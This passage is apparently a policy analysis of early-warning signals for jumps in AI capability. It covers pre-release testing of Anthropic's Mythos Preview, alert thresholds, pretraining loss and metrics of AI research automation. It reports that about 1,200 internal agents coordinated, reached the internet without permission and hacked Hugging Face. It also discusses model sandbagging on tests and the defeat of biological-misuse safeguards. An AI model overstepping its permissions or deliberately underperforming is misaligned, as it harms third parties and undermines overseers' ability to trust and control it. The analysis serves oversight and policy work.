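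The series has gaps that a statistics office would try to avoid. The self-replication figures come from 11 of the 20 tasks in the institute's test, all of them simplified. The report's comparison of safeguards covers only two models. An expert took 10 minutes to find a way around the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second model, released six months later. Testers have found a way around the protections of every system they tried, so the improvement is in how long this takes.

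The institute writes that its report "should not be read as a forecast". It publishes trends without saying what would count as an alarm, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate. A reader could still have extrapolated from the length of cyber tasks, which was doubling about every eight months. That trend implied growth of roughly 40% between the report's publication and the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

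By February 2026 that trend was out of date, and the AI Security Institute had a faster internal estimate of 4.7 months. The estimate was fairly robust, since leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute did not publish it until May, after the release of Mythos Preview.

### How much warning testing gave before Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the release, according to its *System Card* (2026). Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model before release. The British institute was one of them, since it later described its work as "pre-deployment testing". Neither Anthropic nor the institute has said when the tests began. The outside testers probably didn't get the model before Anthropic's staff did, so they would have had at most six weeks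 with it before release.

Anthropic also briefed the US Commerce Department, senior officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before the announcement, and the NSA got access, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The Miami Herald reports that the briefings covered the model's full capabilities. The dates of the briefings aren't public.

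| Date in 2026 | Event | Timing relative to release |
|---|---|---|
| February | British institute estimates faster cyber progress | 38 to 65 days before |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using the model | 42 days before |
| Not disclosed | Government testers get the model | probably 42 days before at most |
| Not disclosed | Anthropic briefs US officials | before the announcement |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives partners access | – |
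| 13 April | British institute publishes its evaluation | 6 days after |
| 13 May | British institute publishes its February estimate | 36 days after |

Testing therefore had a positive lead time for the government, of between a few days and six weeks, but a negative one for the public, by only six days. MLex (2026) dates the institute's evaluation to 13 April, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported the faster doubling time in the week it was released.

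The February estimate was potentially the more valuable warning. It didn't predict Mythos Preview, but it showed that officials' assumption about the pace of progress was wrong by almost half. The public record doesn't show which officials saw it or whether they did anything differently. If the institute had published it immediately, it would have been a public indicator with at least five weeks' lead time.

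An agency may also know about a model but be unable to act on that knowledge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps American banks and power plants defend their networks, still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, although other agencies were using it. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA got full access around the start of summer, but the White House had still set no clear rules for using the model.

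Anthropic's decision to limit the release gave defenders more time than the tests did. Its first model of this class for the general public, Claude Fable 5, was available by mid-June with extra safeguards, which left defenders about two months after the public warning. They had less time if sceptics are right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview, because the AI Security Institute had published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 by early May. Epoch AI's review of the evidence notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

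Less public information is available about the other jumps. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it said it had given the British and American institutes early access to a research version. The institutes published their joint evaluation of the full o1 that December. The British institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. There is no public record of when ministers learned of the results.

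### International reports

The International AI Safety Report is slower because its writers review other people's research and seek agreement among many experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back it. Three of its leaders, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained in Transformer why they added interim updates to the yearly edition. The January 2025 edition was a poor guide to AI by autumn. Between January and October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25%. By August, the length of software task that AI could complete in half of its attempts had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

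The October update, published six months before Mythos Preview, also included a useful sign of the coming cyber gains. In a single attempt, leading models could build a working attack for almost 30% of a set of real software flaws, up from less than 10% at the start of the year. This was evidence of fast growth, not of an approaching jump, but a government could reasonably have started to strengthen its defences.

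The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must assess existing research and write one summary report a year for a UN meeting on AI governance, first scheduled for July 2026. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel could give many countries without a testing institute a trustworthy account of the state of AI. But it doesn't test models, and because it reviews published research on an annual cycle, it can't be expected to give a few weeks' notice of a jump in AI capability.

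### Testing for the skills that come first

The British institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, but the model already existed by then. Testers can give earlier warning by looking for the component skills that a dangerous capability requires.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, uses the term "precursory capabilities" for skills without which a certain action would be impossible. Its paper *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) arranges these "but for" skills in zones that lead from basic abilities towards a "red line", an unacceptable level of risk. Under its proposal, developers would tell a government institute as soon as they found one of these skills. The institutes would alert one another, with stricter secrecy for skills closer to the red line.

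The British institute's self-replication tests measure whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet. A model would have to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, install a copy on a new machine and keep it running. In 2025 the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but poorly at installing copies and keeping access. A government that watches the later stages could learn that the danger is growing before any model completes the whole sequence.

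The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a similar method in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Experts identify a bottleneck, a skill without which a person could not cause serious harm, and test whether a model can supply it. For biological weapons, the bottleneck for novices might be practical laboratory skill. If a model can guide a novice through the laboratory work, the developer adds safeguards or runs a more realistic simulation of the threat.

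The cyber case offers some evidence that partial progress can give warning. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated company attack and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one run in five. The real steps differ in difficulty, but an average of 16 still gave testers good reason to expect that a model would soon finish the attack.

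Precursor tests can also mislead. The forum warns that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. An attacker can also combine two models, using one to generate ideas and another to carry them out. A model may also have the early skills for years without acquiring the last one, in which case each alert would be a false alarm.

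### How far below the danger level to set the alarm

If testers raise the alarm only when a model reaches the dangerous level, nobody has time to prepare. The alert threshold should therefore be lower, with a margin for the progress that models make before the next test and while the government responds. For an ability that doubles at a steady rate, the threshold is

*alert threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((test interval + response time) ÷ doubling time)*

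Suppose a government considers a model dangerous once it can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 hours. It tests the best models every four months and needs another four months to respond, for instance by getting water companies to install security updates. Up to eight months could therefore pass between a test that raises no alert and the end of the response to the next test. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, the alert threshold is 16 ÷ 2^(8 ÷ 8), or 8 hours.

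In the worst case, a model falls just short of 8 hours at one test. Testers then find out four months later that the best model has passed the threshold, and the government still has its four months. Faster progress uses up that time:

| Doubling time | Time from 8 to 16 hours | Time left after a four-month wait for the next test | Threshold needed to keep four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 4 months | 8 hours |
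| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | about 3 weeks | 4.9 hours |
| 4 months | 4 months | none | 4 hours |

The first two rows use the British institute's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026. A government that set its threshold in November would have lost most of its response time by February, even though no single model was a surprise. It would need to recalculate the threshold whenever the estimated growth rate changed.

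A sudden jump can use up the margin even if the growth rate doesn't change. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. If such a model arrived during the four-month wait, capability could advance by up to eleven months of progress, exceeding the eight-month margin, and the model could pass the dangerous level before anyone tested it. To allow for the jump and keep four months to respond, the government would have to lower its threshold to about 4.4 hours. If no jump occurred, the warning could then come 15 months early, and officials might have stopped paying attention by the time the danger arrived.

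More frequent testing is often the better remedy, because it leaves more time to respond without lowering the threshold. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and monthly tests, the 8-hour threshold leaves 3.7 months to respond. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can run mostly automated comparisons within days, while closer tests of bottlenecks take a few days to a couple of weeks. A government could run the quick tests every month and reserve the slow ones for models that score unusually well.

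Testing could happen even earlier, during training. Some developers track a model's benchmark scores and how well it predicts text while they train it, and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. A government would need to know which training runs to watch. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about current and upcoming runs, including the computing power and training methods, and keep those details from competitors.

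### When the testers don't get the model

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. This was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until it had ensured that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported.

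The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organisations reportedly did get Mythos 5.1, so the model still had outside testing. One missing model may seem minor in a series that covers more than 30.

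The gaps in the series may not be random, because companies and governments have most reason to restrict a model when it is unusually capable. The missing model could be the one that would have shown the jump. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI, argues that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A legal duty would help with models developed in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against an American company that never released its model there.

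### When the test gives too low a score

Even with full access, testers can underestimate a model. The British institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring its cyber trend. Without that limit, the newest models succeed too often for the institute to estimate a time horizon. On its simulated networks, the institute allows 100 million tokens, and models were still improving at that limit. The lower limit therefore hides part of what new models can do, but raising it would mean that new results were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The institute publishes both kinds of result, which is a sensible approach.

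Testers also have to find the instructions and software tools that make a model perform best, a process they call elicitation. The institute spent two weeks on this with one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. A criminal group that spent longer on elicitation than the testers might therefore get more out of the same model.

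The model may also change after the test. A month after its first report on Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer version, which finished the simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished a simulated attack on an industrial plant in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can't show the full size of a jump in capability. Anthropic's testers ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, and it solved every challenge every time. Officials can still use a perfect score as a warning that the model has outgrown the test, but they can't extrapolate from it until someone builds a harder test.

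Some models can tell they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The British institute found that models could do this when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. That is only partly reassuring, because the institute's detection methods became less accurate with a larger model and a more complex task. Apollo Research has called for testers to have access to models' internal workings, where signs of sandbagging may be easier to find. More simply, the Frontier Model Forum suggests investigating surprisingly low scores as well as high ones.

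All these errors make a model look less capable than it is. A high score on a well-designed test is therefore good evidence of danger, while a low score is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Models in use before the tests

Pre-release testing can also come too late if the danger starts before release. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely, out of concern that the model might damage the company's systems. Government testers may not have had access to the model by then. Anthropic has sometimes involved them earlier. In September 2025 it said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

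The American executive order wouldn't close this gap. Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for 12 days by 8 March, 30 days before its release. If a company kept a model entirely for its own use, the 30-day period would never begin.

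## Signals inside AI companies

An AI company learns about a new model in stages. Its researchers watch the loss fall during pretraining, train the model further, test it and then let colleagues use it, sometimes to help build the next model. The company releases the model to the public only after these stages, if at all. In December 2026 Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

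A model can do harm before its release. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 internal agents were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They write that much of the evidence governments need about AI research automation will exist only inside the companies.

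### Pretraining loss

The first useful number about a new model is usually its pretraining loss, which companies have normally kept secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argued that developers urgently need a shared measure as a basis for safety standards.

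Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so each can be calculated from the other. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from them if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

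| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

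### How to read the acceleration

Some of the change may come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI concedes that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but is also concerned that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.90 to 1.00. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the switch could have hidden real progress in the early years and made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

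There is also a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power for which it had lacked a good training recipe.

A rough calculation supports this. Under the basic scaling law, with OpenAI's 2020 estimate of 0.05 for the constant *b*, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute (actual compute multiplied by any gain in efficiency). Over the three years and eight months between GPT-4 and Pachocki's post, effective compute would have had to grow about 2.7-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips alone grew faster than that, so OpenAI's loss may have fallen unusually slowly until 2026 and then caught up. The calculation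 is crude because OpenAI estimated the constant on other text, and because the same cut would take more compute if loss cannot fall below some minimum.

If gw is right, the fast rate should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog. But models released during a catch-up are no less capable, so whether this is a catch-up matters more for forecasting 2027 than for judging whether 2026 warranted a warning.

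Two general measures of capability, Epoch's index and METR's own MCI, did not break from their trends in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap between loss and these measures, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so two models with the same loss can gain different amounts from working through a problem at length. It offered this hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its main research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the indexes may also be missing something. Either way, the loss alone doesn't show that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster.

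### Whether earlier access to the loss would have helped

Even if OpenAI had privately reported each loss to a government as soon as it measured it, the government would have had no warning of reasoning models. The table gives losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as the Japanese site oaoage reports them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
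| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with about the same loss.

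GPT-4.5 could even have set off a false alarm. OpenAI released it in February 2025, nine and a half months after GPT-4o. At METR's old rate, its improvement in loss would have taken about 15 months, so it was nearly six months ahead of trend. Yet it scored lower than o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. An official who watched only the loss would have missed the jump in capability that came with o1, and then perhaps reacted to GPT-4.5, a weaker model.

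Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That period includes the whole acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI found in three of the four capability measures it examined, so the loss would have been falsely reassuring throughout.

It would not have helped much with the cyber jump of April 2026 either. OpenAI's figures didn't cover Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also beat the cyber trend that spring, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, by Mowshowitz's reading. Anthropic's own loss curve might have helped more. The company must have known the loss of Mythos Preview before its staff started using the model on 24 February, so a government given the figure at that point would have had more than six weeks' notice of whatever it showed. But Anthropic didn't publish its curve until December.

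The strongest evidence that the loss can serve as a warning comes from June to September 2026, when the mathematics results and GPT-6 Astra arrived. On METR's fitted line, the loss fell by about 0.05 in the four months after February, which would have taken more than two years at the old rate. By June, a government with these figures would have had good reason to expect a large general gain. The government would have been less certain than METR was in November, because fewer models lay beyond the bend in the line. METR dates models by their release, so OpenAI knew each loss earlier than METR's dates suggest, but we can't calculate how much earlier without knowing when OpenAI finished pretraining each model.

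Nobody could have predicted from the loss which abilities would jump. Pachocki linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematics only after seeing the results. Mowshowitz reports a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is also vague about what will happen, though fairly specific about when. At METR's new rate, OpenAI would reach that range four and a half to six months after reaching 0.76.

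Kaplan (2026), who is Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a similar assessment in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

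A company could also manipulate its perplexity figure if much depended on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but probably not every subtler one.

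### Compute efficiency

Gains in compute efficiency are a second signal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines them as the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance. If reaching a benchmark score takes half as much compute this year as last year, the gain is 50%.

Suppose a company needed 8 × 10²⁵ calculations in January 2025 to train a model that scores 60% on a test of research skills, but only 2 × 10²⁵ in January 2026. Its training efficiency has improved fourfold. If the company also doubles the compute in its largest run, its effective compute grows eightfold (2 × 4), but a government that counted only chips would see only a doubling.

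Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which is a reasonable guide to the normal pace. Some of the newest evidence suggests that efficiency now matters more than the size of the largest training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less. That upper limit is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023. If training runs had grown as fast as the world's chips since then, they would have been almost 50 times larger than GPT-4's by June 2026. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a company could in principle reach the frontier without exceeding that threshold.

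Benchmark scores alone can mislead about efficiency, because a model that scores higher may also cost ten times as much to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made much of their progress on advanced benchmarks only by becoming more expensive to use. It therefore uses prices as well as scores to track how the cost of a given result changes.

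Compute efficiency can give earlier warning to people inside an AI company than to outsiders. Outsiders can estimate it only after the company has released a model and they have worked out its training compute, so for them it is a coincident indicator at best. DeepSeek-R1 was strikingly efficient, but analysts learned this from the released model. Inside a company, researchers typically try a new method on small models first. If a small model reaches the usual loss with half the compute, they may use the method in a large run that takes three months or more, then spend further time on reinforcement learning and testing. The first sign of the gain could come half a year before outsiders see the finished model.

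Results from small experiments would also produce false alarms, because some methods that improve a small model do nothing for a large one. The company's own forecast for its next large training run already accounts for this, so a government would learn more from that forecast.

### What to measure about research automation

The third signal is the share of a company's own research that AI does. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and human oversight. Five are especially relevant to warning of dangerous jumps in capability.

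| Metric | What the company counts | Change that suggests more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI's results on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing which idea to test | Higher scores |
| Researcher time | Hours that staff spend on each kind of work | Less time on tasks that AI can do |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest |
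| Division of compute | Shares used for training, for experiments and for running AI internally | A larger share for running AI internally |
| Capital share | Spending on compute as a share of all research spending | A rising share |

Scores on research evaluations should rise before the other signals, since a model has to be able to do a task before a company can hand that task over to it. Chan and colleagues call these evaluations a leading indicator of AI's potential to do research. Most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing ideas. Real research also has vaguer goals and slower feedback than a test, so rising scores show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. By September 2026 the best models could do research tasks that take experts hours or days, yet GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could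 complete.

Time-tracking software could record how researchers spend their days. If a researcher goes from writing code for 25 hours a week to writing it for five and checking AI-written code for 20, the change appears in that week's data. This would measure automation roughly as it happens, before it affects the next model. The main obstacle is privacy.

Headcount is likely to lag, as it does in other industries, and a company may even hire more people because AI has made each of them more productive. If its best researchers gain the most from AI, a widening productivity gap between them and the rest might appear sooner.

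The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If a company spends $8 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on researchers, its capital share is 80%. Doubling the compute spending raises the share to 89%, whether the extra money goes to a bigger training run or to thousands of AI agents that do research. The division of compute would distinguish the two. It may also change before the other organisational metrics, because a company has to set aside compute before the agents can start work.

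Besides compute efficiency, the list includes trials that compare humans, AI and mixed teams on research tasks, and staff surveys on how much AI helps them. The other six metrics mainly concern oversight: red-teaming of oversight systems, misalignment evaluations, AI use in high-stakes decisions, retrospectives on oversight effectiveness, AI subversion incidents and AI permission lists.

### What companies have reported

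The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's reports of June and September 2026, as cited by later papers and news outlets.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code shipped per engineer | 1 (before 2025) | about 8 times as much (2026) |
| Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
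| Speed-up on a fixed task of improving training code | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |
| How often AI chose a better next step than the researcher had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The share of new code written by AI is the best known of these figures and probably the least informative. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The share therefore hardly distinguishes between the companies. At Anthropic, it can rise by only 20 more percentage points, however much the models improve. It also counts a line of routine code the same as a line that contains a new idea.

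The volume of code has similar problems. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2025, but nobody thinks research there goes eight times as fast. When code takes less effort to write, people write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates from the eightfold rise, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents make individual researchers a little more than twice as productive. Volume also doesn't measure quality. METR found in March that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a common benchmark's tests.

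The two evaluation results, from BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, are closer to research. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code run four times as fast, compared with the model's 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic tested the model on sessions from just before a researcher took a wrong turn, so the 64% covers only cases where the human did badly. It doesn't mean that the model's judgement beats a researcher's 64% of the time in general.

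The most striking figure is the share of work that Claude "leads", which rose from 1% to 26% in only five months. Claude leads when it does most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. One company classified its own work, and both figures depend on where it drew the line between leading and collaborating.

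None of these figures gave the public advance warning of Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the code share in June, two months after the release. The share had been rising since early 2025, so anyone inside the company who tracked it would have known that automation was under way, but not when a jump was coming. The 52-fold speed-up came from testing Mythos Preview itself, so nobody could have known about it before the model existed. Anthropic could still have reported it to a government before the release.

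The August figure was more timely. Anthropic published it about a month later, in September, between six and ten weeks before releasing Fable 5.2, which turned out to be about nine weeks ahead of Epoch's trend. But this is a single case, and the jump was well below a six-month threshold.

### How automation could feed on itself

Research automation could cause jumps as well as give warning of them, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Hardware improvements have a similar loop, but new chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can use a better model for research almost immediately. In a September paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

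The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find. Economists write the balance between the two as *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, if the total research effort so far doubles, software becomes 2^r times as good. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is 2^r times as good does 2^r times as much research each month. But the next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last one, so

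*time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2 ÷ 2^r*

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes six months and that *r* stays the same.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | never |
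| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | never |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | about 3.5 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 2 weeks | about 1 year |

Researchers have estimated *r* from historical data for three areas of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that with *r* in this range and no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

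All three central estimates of *r* are above 1, but the data are limited and each estimate is quite uncertain. Nobody has observed a company with fully automated research, and returns that held for human researchers may not hold for a million copies of one model that tend to have the same ideas. *r* could also fall as the easy improvements run out. According to the paper, productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

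*r* is useful for warning mainly because it helps governments judge how urgent the automation figures are. If *r* is 0.8, rapid automation brings one burst of progress that fades. If it is 1.9, there may be about a year between full automation and changes too fast for any ministry to follow, so officials would have to act on signs of partial automation. Better estimates of *r* would require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

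### Whether automation explains the recent gains

Capability and automation have risen together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but no one explained OpenAI's that way, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic may have sped up simply because it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

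Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), prefers a mixture of causes. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that one jump at Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. The jump could come from a larger model, and the faster progress from using that model for research. METR had argued against a jump alone. The chart has so few models that several explanations fit, and the data can't show how much of the gain automation has caused.

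If nostalgebraist is right, the rising code share was a by-product of better models, as business adoption largely was. A government could test this by asking companies to run controlled comparisons in which some teams work without the newest model for a few weeks.

### Lagging figures with no threshold

Bodkin and colleagues object that most of the proposed metrics are lagging proxies. Staff can report a productivity gain from AI only after it has happened, and the effect on efficiency appears later still. This objection is correct about code share, headcount and probably staff surveys. Bodkin and colleagues also ask what value of any metric would indicate too much risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a level at which its figures would trigger limits.

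It is less convincing for research evaluations and the division of compute. A high score on a research evaluation comes after a model is built but before that model has done much research, and so before the next model. The share of AI-led work also lags behind the current model's abilities, but it may rise before the next model's abilities do.

The missing thresholds are a harder problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who fears that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the actual danger. They propose an audit in which staff must explain their work without AI's help, and development of that work stops if they can't. This would give a clear rule for action. But the audit tests whether people still understand the research, and a company whose staff understood everything could still produce a sudden jump.

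A government could set a threshold that triggers an inquiry without forbidding companies to cross it. For example, it could ask a company for an explanation and test its newest internal model whenever the share of AI-led work there rises by more than ten percentage points in a quarter. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months would almost certainly have triggered an inquiry. Nobody knows how often such a rule would give false alarms, because the only published series covers five months at one company.

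### Compute and slow experiments

Automation might also rise without making models improve much faster, because researchers' work is only part of the process. Suppose a new model takes two months of work on ideas, code and analysis, plus a three-month training run. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole process still takes 3.2 months, so progress is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

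Experiments use compute as well. If the compute needed to test an idea grows in proportion to the size of frontier models, a software-driven explosion isn't possible, according to the limited evidence that Chan, Winter and colleagues review. Millions of automated researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Training data could also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where checking an answer requires a slow physical experiment.

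Each of these points has a reply. Companies can keep improving one model after pretraining instead of starting a new long run, and efficiency gains shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to predict more. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own practice problems and check the answers quickly. AI research has the same advantage, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the model improves.

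No one outside the AI companies can currently say whether compute is the bottleneck in automated AI research, but the companies could check their own records. If it is, a company that automates its research should soon have experiments waiting for chips, while its monthly efficiency gains stay about the same. If it isn't, those gains should grow as AI leads a larger share of the work.

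## How governments could collect better warning data

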